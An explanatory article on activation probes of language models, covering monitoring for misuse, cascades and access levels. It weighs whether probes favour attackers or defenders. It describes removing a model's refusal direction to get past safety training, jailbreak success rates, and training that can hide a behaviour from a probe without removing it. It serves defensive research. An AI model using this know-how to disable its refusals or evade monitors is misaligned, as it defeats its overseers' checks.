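# Cheap probes of a language model's activations: do they favour attackers or defenders?

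## What a probe is and who can use one

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numbers to estimate whether the text the model is processing has some property. The property might be the truth of a statement, the sentiment of a review or the harmful intent of a user. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, and researchers at first used them to learn what neural networks encode internally. AI companies have since begun to run them on live traffic. Google DeepMind, for example, uses them to detect attempts to use its Gemini models for cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

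A probe adds little computation because it does a small amount of arithmetic on activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway. Building one requires labelled examples but not a new model. The same examples also yield a direction in which someone who runs the model can push its activations. One such direction, the refusal direction, influences whether the model declines a request. A provider can therefore use the technique to detect harmful use, and a person who has downloaded a model can use it to weaken the model's refusals. Whether probes favour attackers or defenders depends on how well each use works and what access each side has.

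### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it received. After any layer, a token's vector is therefore its input vector plus the outputs of all the blocks up to and including that layer (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is the activation that most probes read.

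Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 2,304 numbers for every token, so a 1,000-token prompt produces about 60 million numbers. A probe usually needs only a small part of them. Kramár and colleagues take one vector per token from a single layer near the middle of the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

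### From a concept direction to a linear probe

Suppose a researcher runs a model on two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless, records an activation for each request, and averages the activations within each set. If μ₁ is the harmful mean and μ₀ is the harmless mean, the difference μ₁ − μ₀ is a concept direction that points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Dividing it by its length gives a unit direction.

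A linear probe turns an activation h into a score:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a direction, and w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the products. The constant b shifts the result, and the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps it to a score between 0 and 1. The probe flags the activation if the score exceeds a threshold. The direction w can be the difference of means, or it can come from logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two classes, while logistic regression uses every training example and can find a direction that separates the classes better.

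Suppose activations have two dimensions, with a harmful mean of (3, 1) and a harmless mean of (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the unit direction is (1, 0), and projecting an activation onto it gives the first coordinate. The threshold is 2, halfway between the projected means. The probe flags the activation (2.6, 0.4), which projects to 2.6, but not (1.8, 5), which projects to 1.8. In the sigmoid form, with b = −2 and a cut-off of 0.5, their scores are about 0.65 and 0.45.

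The second of these activations lies about four units from either mean, in a region where the researcher had no examples, yet it gets the same score as (1.8, 1), which is close to the harmless examples. This happens because a linear probe's score depends only on an activation's position along the probe's direction, which in Gemma 2 2B is one dimension out of 2,304. The probe therefore takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it can completely miss a change in how the model represents harmful requests if the change doesn't occur along that direction.

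A conversation has many tokens, so a monitor also has to combine many scores into one. The simplest method is to average them, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in an Anthropic report, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that a short dangerous passage in a long prompt can have little effect on the average. Other designs address this problem, but most still start from the linear score.

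### Reading a direction and steering along it

A provider that monitors a model only reads its activations, while steering changes them as the model runs. Software adds a direction v, scaled by a number a, to the activation h, giving h + a·v, and the later layers compute from the altered vector. In the example above, adding 2 times (1, 0) to the harmless mean (1, 1) gives the harmful mean (3, 1).

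A direction that predicts a behaviour does not necessarily produce it. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example both coordinates vary around their means with variance 1 and tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it can't predict harm by itself. But because the two are correlated, a good classifier can use the second coordinate to subtract some of the noise in the first. The best linear probe then points along (1, −0.8) instead of (1, 0). If the scatter is bell-shaped, this raises the chance that a random harmful example outscores a random harmless one from about 92% to about 99%. However, pushing an activation along (1, −0.8) also lowers the second coordinate, which has no obvious use for steering because harmful examples are no lower on that coordinate, on average, than harmless ones.

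The tilted direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance within each class. Sadeghi and Becker, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, tested a range of directions from roughly this one to the plain difference of means. They used three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and compared directions at an equal side effect on unrelated text, so that differences in steering strength would not skew the results. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading the concept in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) had already reported that difference-of-means directions affect a model's output significantly more than logistic-regression directions do. Sadeghi and Becker did not test harmful intent, so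 their result applies to misuse monitors only by analogy, but the statistical reason behind it is general.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 real things and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly. But when the researchers steered along the difference of means between the groups, the model declined less often and made up more answers. Steering along a different detection direction, built from the model's output vocabulary, cut fabrication from roughly 70% to 40%. For another behaviour, wrapping output in code formatting, a single direction both detected the habit and removed it on every query. A direction that detects a behaviour therefore sometimes controls it too, but Galeone and colleagues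 found no way to predict this from the angle between separately built directions.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model encoding a concept and relying on it. A model that screens résumés, for example, may encode an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. A monitor can work as long as the model encodes harmfulness where a probe can read it, but steering works only if later layers rely on whatever the direction changes. A good detection result therefore does not show that an attacker can steer the model, nor does successful steering show that a defender has a good detector.

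### Measuring errors

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so both are needed to judge a monitor.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can flag mostly harmless conversations. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It would catch 90 of the harmful conversations but also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. A provider that blocked every flagged conversation would soon frustrate its customers. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

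Researchers often summarise a classifier by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the ranking is right in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it averages over many thresholds that no provider would use. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect conversations with serious real-world consequences. Their best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data, but on the test data their best probe caught only 43% of these conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the measure only over false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. It is hard to know from a plain AUROC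 alone how well a probe would work in service.

### Cascades

False alarms do much less harm if a flag leads to a second look instead of a block. A cascade uses this idea by running a check that needs little compute on everything, and one that needs more only where the first is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the conversation passes. If it is at or above τ₂, the system flags the conversation immediately. If it is in between, a second language model, called a text monitor, reads the conversation and classifies it. McKenzie and colleagues instead send on a fixed share of cases, those with scores closest to the median, and average the two monitors' scores.

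Cunningham and colleagues calculate the compute a cascade uses on harmless traffic as the first stage's compute plus f times the second stage's, where f is the fraction of that traffic that reaches the second stage. By their illustrative figures, a probe adds about 0.1% to the compute needed to run the main model, and a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size adds about 25%. If 5% of harmless traffic goes on to that classifier, the two stages together add 0.1 + 0.05 × 25, or 1.35%. The researchers warn that a prompt which the first stage wrongly treats as safe never reaches the stronger second stage, so a cascade that does well on a fixed test set may do worse against people who are trying to get through it.

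### Four parties and their access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard terms for access to an AI system. Black-box access lets someone send inputs to the system and study its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (which show how a small change in each number would alter the result) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access covers everything in between. The paper is about auditors, but the same terms apply to attackers and defenders. Four parties matter for probes.

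| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | The user's own prompts, the replies, any visible block | The next prompt |
| Holder of open weights | Weights, activations, any filter released with the model | All of these |
| Provider of a hosted model | Weights, activations, users' text, the probe's scores | The model, the probe, its threshold, who has an account |
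| Model in training against a probe | Nothing in the ordinary sense; the probe's score enters the training signal | Its own weights, through training |

The user of a hosted model has black-box access and usually cannot tell whether a probe is running or which of several safeguards stopped a request. If the model's weights are also public, however, the user can download and study them, while the provider keeps the probe and its threshold private. Under the definitions of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, this user has grey-box access.

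*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights and enough code to run it on any input. Anyone who holds such a model has everything a provider has except other people's traffic. A developer may ship a probe monitor with the model, but the holder decides whether to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external filters of this kind trivial to disable. A shipped probe is still useful to a person or company that wants protection, but it does nothing against a holder who means harm, however accurate it is.

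The provider of a hosted model is the only party in the table that can run a probe on other people's requests and enforce the result. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes how software does this while a model serves many users at once. An inline probe runs during generation and can stop a request. An asynchronous probe works through a queue, adds no delay to the reply and can only observe. The delay an inline probe adds grows with the number of positions it reads and with its own computation, but does not depend on the size of the monitored model. With vLLM, a widely used serving engine, the model produces at least one more token after the probe fires before the request stops.

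The last row of the table is the model in training, which does not have access to anything in the way a person does. It is included because developers sometimes use a probe's score as part of the training objective, to discourage behaviour that the probe detects. Fel and colleagues write the general form as L = R + λω, where R is the ordinary training loss, ω measures how strongly the unwanted concept shows up and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training can lower ω by removing the behaviour, or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects a behaviour that is still there. The second outcome can happen without any intention on the model's part, which is why Fel and colleagues avoid the word "obfuscation". The developer keeps some control, because they can run the probe on the model as it changes or on a frozen copy from before the training, and can fit a new probe afterwards.

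### What it would mean to favour one side

Military strategists use the term "offence–defence balance", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as a comparison of what each side must invest to win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people have used the term for spending, extent of damage and difficulty, and doubts that an overall verdict is very useful. For probes, we can specify which measure we mean. Four measures cover most of what the studies report: set-up cost, running cost, success rate, and which side can respond last.

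Most of the effort in setting up a probe goes into getting labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues improved a probe noticeably by adding only 32 examples from the setting where it was to run to their synthetic training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a report from the AI company Reflection AI, Alfano, Stein and colleagues used more than a million labelled pieces of agents' work. These figures suggest that anyone can easily get a rough direction, but that a monitor fit for a large service takes far more data. An attacker with a private copy of a model can put up with a rough direction, because its errors don't affect innocent users.

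Attackers and defenders both need little extra computation. The probe of Alfano and colleagues has about 350,000 parameters, and the model it monitors, Beam-501B, is more than a million times larger. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced the system's output by 0.6%, given one extra graphics processor. Its threshold was set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless traces. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a millionth of the computation that text monitors need. For someone who holds open weights, steering takes one vector addition per token at each layer where it is applied. The hardware that runs the model is the larger expense, and the attacker has to pay for it with or without steering.

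Success rates are harder to compare, because defenders and attackers measure success differently. Defenders measure recall at a false-positive rate that users will tolerate, and they should test it against attackers who know about the probe and adapt to it. Attackers measure the share of harmful requests that get a competent answer, so a method that stops a model from refusing but leaves its answers incoherent helps them little. Probes favour defenders where recall stays high under adaptation and the monitor needs less compute than the alternatives, and attackers where a direction that takes little compute to find reliably yields competent harmful answers and nobody can stop its use.

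That last condition depends on which side can respond last. A provider that finds a gap in its monitor can retrain the probe, move the threshold, close accounts or withdraw the model, and the attacker must then start over against the changed system. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, learned from outside testers that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the earlier version. By contrast, OpenAI cannot reliably recall copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month.

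## Experiments on single directions: what they give each side

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless ones. A developer can therefore reinforce a model's safety training with the same direction that an attacker would remove. Monitoring, however, requires a direction that tracks whether a request is harmful, which may not be the one that makes the model refuse. Later experiments have tested how much a single direction explains and whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

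### Is refusal a single direction?

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides harm, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something the model cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that did not. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

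Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect: the model refused more requests of every kind. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals. A direction computed from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while one computed from harmful requests produced refusals that mentioned safety and illegality. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into a small number of active features. The 11 kinds of refusal share a core of features and differ in a longer tail of specialised ones.

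Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, also reject the single-direction account. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found several directions that control refusal independently of each other, as well as "cones" of directions, in which any mixture of a few basic directions with non-negative weights also controls refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), however, reports that the refusal direction for harmful requests stays much the same across tasks, and that harmless requests the model wrongly refuses have activations that overlap with those of requests it answers.

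So changing a single direction is an effective way to control refusal, even though the direction does not fully describe it. That incompleteness does little to protect a defender, because an attacker only needs to control refusal. The details the direction misses matter more to a developer who wants to reduce needless refusals without weakening justified ones.

### Using the direction to strengthen refusal

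Rank-One Safety Injection, or ROSI, builds the refusal direction permanently into a model's weights. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, compute this direction, ŝ, as a unit difference of means over 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Each attention and feed-forward block ends in a matrix W that writes to the residual stream. ROSI replaces every such matrix with

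W′ = W + α·ŝ·w̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W and α sets the strength. The added matrix has rank one, which means that it can only push the output along one direction, ŝ.

For an input x, the block's output changes from Wx to Wx + α(w̄·x)ŝ. The number w̄·x is the average of the entries of Wx, so the added term is proportional to that average. If Wx is (3, 1), ŝ is (1, 0) and α is 0.1, the average is 2 and the new output is (3.2, 1). If the average is negative, the added term reverses direction, so the method relies on how the blocks behave on typical inputs. It needs no training and adds no computation when the model runs.

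Abu Shairah and colleagues tested nine chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary safety training, and four Dolphin models, whose makers trained them to ignore safety rules. They measured refusal on 550 harmful instructions in 11 categories and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. They checked for needless refusals on 512 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. The table gives results for seven of the models.

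| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Dolphin 3.0, Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% → 46.0% | 100% → 99.4% |
| Dolphin 3.0, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
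| Dolphin 3.0, Mistral 24B | 64.4% → 92.0% | 100% → 100% |

The edit also helped against prompts written to get past refusals. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of such prompts, their success rate against Qwen2.5 7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than half a point for most models.

These results call for caution for two reasons. First, a model that refuses plainly worded harmful requests may still comply with disguised ones. The 8-billion-parameter Dolphin model refused every plain harmful request after the edit, but one family of jailbreak prompts still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%. Second, Alpaca is an easy test of needless refusal, because few of its requests look dangerous. Joad and colleagues used a harder set of 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unmodified model got half of each group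 wrong. When they steered strongly towards refusal, most directions pushed the refusal rate above 90% for both groups, and accuracy stayed near 50%. They pushed much harder than ROSI does, but their result shows that pushing along a refusal direction does not by itself make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The Dolphin models refused so little that there was hardly any refusal signal to extract. Abu Shairah and colleagues got around this by adding a system prompt that told the models to reject harmful requests, recording the activations, and then removing the prompt. When they recorded the activations without the prompt, the edit made three of the four Dolphin models refuse less than before. A developer can therefore restore refusals that someone has trained away, but this takes more care than strengthening refusals that are still there.

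### Do models represent harm and refusal separately?

If a model represented harm and refusal along the same direction, removing that direction would also stop a monitor from detecting harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They collected a model's activations on harmful instructions it refused and harmless ones it accepted, which gave them two clusters. They then checked which cluster the activations fell into when the model wrongly accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one.

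How the activations clustered depended on the token. At the last token of the user's instruction, they clustered by harmfulness, so a harmful instruction that the model accepted was closer to the other harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the instruction, they clustered by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so the same instruction was closer to the harmless ones. The two positions give two directions, and in Llama 2 their cosine similarity is only about 0.1, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues.

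Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless prompt can make a model refuse, so we can't use refusal rates to distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Steering a harmless prompt along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

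The second result is ambiguous by itself, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that models use to refuse. A reader raised a version of this objection under the researchers' post about the paper. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be shallow, acting directly on the words of refusal instead of on a deeper decision to decline. Harmful prompts are a better test, because the correct answer is "Certainly" and the slides show the refusal direction changing it to "No". If that direction had raised the model's estimate of harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". The test therefore separates the two directions, although it is weaker evidence of what a model "believes" than the paper's language suggests.

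Training a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal harmfulness signal, which is an important finding for defenders. Zhao and colleagues used that signal to build Latent Guard, which classifies an instruction by the cluster its activation falls into. On prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

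Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested the separation on a wider range of models. The study covers 12 small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They come from four families, each with a base model without chat training, a chat model, and a chat model with the refusal direction removed. A harmfulness direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.982. Removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003. In the same study, Latent Guard did worse than Llama Guard 3 on ordinary harmful prompts, so its advantage on persuasion may not hold in general.

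The signal may be less stable at a useful threshold than AUROC suggests. Llorente-Saguer's results for a simpler difference-of-means direction imply that recall at a 1% false-positive rate was about 4 to 13 percentage points lower in the models without refusal than in the chat models they came from. These gaps are uncertain because, with 750 harmless test prompts, the threshold is set by only seven or eight false alarms. Still, a provider should measure recall again after any change to a model.

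How well a probe works without the refusal direction also depends on which tokens it reads. Llorente-Saguer found an angle of about 73 degrees between a harmfulness direction taken across all of a prompt's tokens and the refusal direction at the final token. Deleting the refusal direction from the recorded activations changed the all-token probe's AUROC by at most 0.02, but lowered the AUROC of a probe that read the final token by 0.19 to 0.40. A provider that wants its monitor to keep working after refusal is removed should therefore probe the whole prompt, not only its final token.

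The two signals may be separate because they form at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed OLMo 3 7B through training, using copies published by its developer. The directions that represent moral content were nearly final by the end of pretraining, when the model had only learned to predict text. At that stage, the refusal direction had only a weak forerunner, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its final form. Removing refusal from the finished model hardly changed its moral judgements. Llorente-Saguer's results fit this explanation, since harmful prompts were already easy to separate in the base models, before any training to refuse.

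Other evidence gives reasons to rely less on this separation. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that it depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. In a multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the change that accompanies refusal was close to perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer. But harmful and harmless prompts were also poorly separated there, so a signal that is independent of refusal can still be too weak for a good monitor. The prompts' averages differed by at most 0.95 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if the scores are bell-shaped.

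The clearest counter-evidence comes from *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), which introduces a scanner that detects altered safety training. In tests across 14 models, some alterations left a gap of at least 3.3 standard deviations between harmful and harmless content, but the gap was only 0.5 to 1.4 in base models and Dolphin models. This conflicts with Llorente-Saguer's finding that base models separate the two well. The studies read activations in different places and ways, which may explain some of the conflict, and the scanner's measurements are noisy, with a typical confidence interval 3.4 standard deviations wide. These results suggest that a harmfulness signal often survives the loss of refusal, but that a provider has to check this for each model and each kind of change.

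### Defences that use the separation

Developers can also connect recognition and refusal on purpose. Chua and colleagues do this with HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. They measure p_harm, the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref, the corresponding figure for refusal at the end of the prompt. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

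max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

which reaches zero only when both values are at least m. For a harmless prompt it is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), so training discourages both signals.

A similar penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Chua and colleagues added it because they found that some disguised requests keep the harmfulness signal low while the model reads the prompt, but the signal returns as the model writes its answer. Other terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. The attack success rate, averaged over four kinds of attack, fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen2.5 7B, and needless refusals also fell.

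HARC makes the harmfulness and refusal directions more alike in the layers it trains. Removing refusal from such a model might therefore also damage the harmfulness signal that a monitor could use, although Chua and colleagues did not test this. HARC still looks worthwhile for a provider whose users can only send prompts.

Defenders can also steer a model along a harmfulness direction. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) treats harmfulness in Llama 3.1 8B as a set of related directions for different kinds of harm. Steering along the dominant direction nearly eliminated harmful responses to a set of jailbreak prompts and made the model slightly less useful.

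A provider can also run the detector on an unaltered model, which avoids the question of what survives. An independent researcher tried this with Falcon3 1B, disabling the model's refusals and screening its prompts with a classifier that ran on a separate, intact copy. The classifier's first stage compares 36 activation values, six from each of the last six layers, with a stored pattern. The researcher chose these values because they differed most between 250 harmful and 250 harmless training prompts, relative to their spread. If the first stage flags a prompt, the intact copy reads it again and writes a verdict to block or pass it. The system blocked 99 of 100 harmful test prompts and took about 60% less time than the original model needed to write its refusals.

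The experiment used one model with a billion parameters, and 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 95% to almost 100%. The harmful prompts came from a single collection, and nobody tried to fool the classifier. The intact model also refused 98 of the same 100 prompts by itself, so the gain was mostly in speed. The experiment doesn't show that harmfulness is separate from refusal, because the probe read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal. The probe worked because the copy still had its refusal direction. Still, the result illustrates that protection can come from a part of the system that the attacker has not changed.

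### What each side needs to get started

Attackers and defenders need much the same things to work with a single direction. Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts of each kind to find refusal directions, and ROSI uses 50 pairs. Llorente-Saguer's difference-of-means probe stopped improving at about 50 examples of each kind, while a more carefully fitted version kept improving up to 100. Once the activations are on disk, computing a difference of means takes less than a millisecond.

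Llorente-Saguer used a laptop graphics processor with 8 gigabytes of memory, which was enough for models of about a billion parameters. The safety scanner needs 24 gigabytes for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 80 gigabytes for models of 70 billion or more. These requirements favour neither side, except that a provider already owns the machines.

Defenders need a better result than attackers do. Even on short, plainly worded English prompts, Llorente-Saguer's better probe missed about a fifth of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate, which would make it a weak monitor for a large service. Zhao and colleagues write in their post that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more uniform. If so, a defender needs examples of every kind of harm the monitor should catch, while an attacker can weaken refusals across many categories by changing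 one direction.

Attackers also need less skill than defenders. Reblitz-Richardson notes that open software now automates the removal of refusals, and Llorente-Saguer downloaded models that others had already altered. Once one person has altered an open-weight model and shared it, others can use it without repeating the work. Probes don't always carry over so easily. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four model families, a direction fitted on the base model worked almost as well on the chat model. In Gemma 3, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 75.1% to 17.5%, although a newly fitted direction worked well. A provider that updates its model may have to refit its probe, but it can reuse its labelled examples.

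### Where the symmetry ends

The calculations are similar, but only someone who controls the running model can use them. Users of a hosted model cannot remove the refusal direction, undo a defensive edit or switch off a monitor, even if they know how each one works.

Someone who holds the weights can do all of these things, so they can also remove the protection that ROSI or HARC adds to a released model. A holder who wants protection, such as a company that downloads a model from a stranger, could run the safety scanner in 10 to 40 seconds to check for altered safety training. The scanner classified 10 of 14 models correctly but misses some alterations, so its paper recommends also testing the model's behaviour.

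The separation between harm and refusal is most valuable when one party can change a model that another party runs. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. A customer could train away the model's refusals, deliberately or by accident, but the provider would still see the activations and could block the output. If the harmfulness signal survives that training, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the provider has a safeguard that does not depend on the model refusing.

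## Tests of probe monitors on held-out data

To serve as such a safeguard, a probe must work well on conversations unlike its training examples. Researchers test this on held-out data, which they keep out of training. The test is easy to pass if the held-out examples come from the same collection as the training examples, and much harder if they differ in source, length or style. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new data. The harder test is more relevant to providers, whose users write unfamiliar prompts every day.

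### Synthetic training data, outside test data

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used only synthetic text for training and tested the probes on conversations from other sources. Most high-stakes conversations are legitimate, so the probes are not misuse detectors, but misuse detectors face the same problem of generalising to new data.

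OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote the training data. It first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same field and with the same kinds of people, and then a message that someone might send in each. The researchers varied the language, length, tone and style so that a probe could not use these to predict the label. They also removed ambiguous examples and ones that a simple word-counting classifier could recognise from words such as "trivial". About 8,000 examples remained.

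The six test sets included everyday chats, dialogues with software tools, medical notes and posts about mental health. Across them, the attention probe (explained below) had a mean AUROC of 0.916, close to that of text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest text monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, did better, but the margin is unclear because the paper gives its AUROC as 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe's recall was 43% and the best text monitor's was 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could run alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

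The figures at a 1% false-alarm rate are also rough. One medical test set has only 86 conversations, half of them low-stakes, so a single false alarm puts the rate above 2%. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o, although people who checked samples of the labels mostly agreed with them.

The probe's advantage is that it takes little computation to run. The earlier estimate of a millionth of the computation compares the attention probe's 16,384 operations per token with about 16 billion for a text monitor with 8 billion parameters. It leaves out the computation needed to produce the activations, which is reasonable only when a provider monitors its own model. Anyone who had to run a second model to get the activations would lose most of the saving.

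The probes' performance varied a lot between test sets. On one set of adversarial prompts, they beat every text monitor except the largest, but on the mental health posts they did worse than nearly all of them, and McKenzie and colleagues could not explain why. Single words caused some errors. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". They also wrote high-stakes prompts that the probe scored too low. Still, the probe did not depend on vocabulary alone, since a classifier trained on the same examples but using only word statistics did far worse.

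Adding a little training data from the intended setting improved the probes more than any change to their design. Probes trained on both these examples and the synthetic ones outperformed even the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the text monitors the same extra training, so this does not show that probes are better when both kinds of monitor have equal data.

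Alfano and colleagues found a similar pattern in their work on cyber misuse by AI agents. Probes trained on simulated tool responses did almost as well on runs with working tools as probes trained on such runs. They scored 0.012 lower on AUROC restricted to low false-positive rates. But adding examples from deployment and from outside vendors improved detection on held-out data from those sources. A defender can therefore build a first probe from synthetic data before seeing any real misuse, but will probably need real traffic to make it work well.

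### Why averaging fails on long prompts

The most detailed public test of probes for misuse is a January 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts inputs of about a million tokens. The training set was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Storing and loading the activations for long prompts takes a lot of resources, so in all but one comparison the probes were trained without long prompts and then had to handle them.

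The simplest design averages a linear score over all n tokens. If x_j is the activation at token j, the mean probe computes

f = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

and flags the prompt if f is above a threshold. Suppose that each token of a harmful passage scores 5, every other token scores −1 and the threshold is 0. A 20-token harmful passage in a 100-token prompt gives an average of (20 × 5 − 80)/100 = 0.2, and the probe flags it. In a 1,000-token prompt the same passage gives (100 − 980)/1,000 = −0.88, and the probe misses it. The harmful tokens score exactly what they did before, but the harmless ones outnumber them.

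An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns x_j into a shorter vector y_j. The probe has several "heads", and each head h has a query vector q_h, which sets how much a token counts, and a value vector v_h, which sets its score:

f = Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j)(v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) ]

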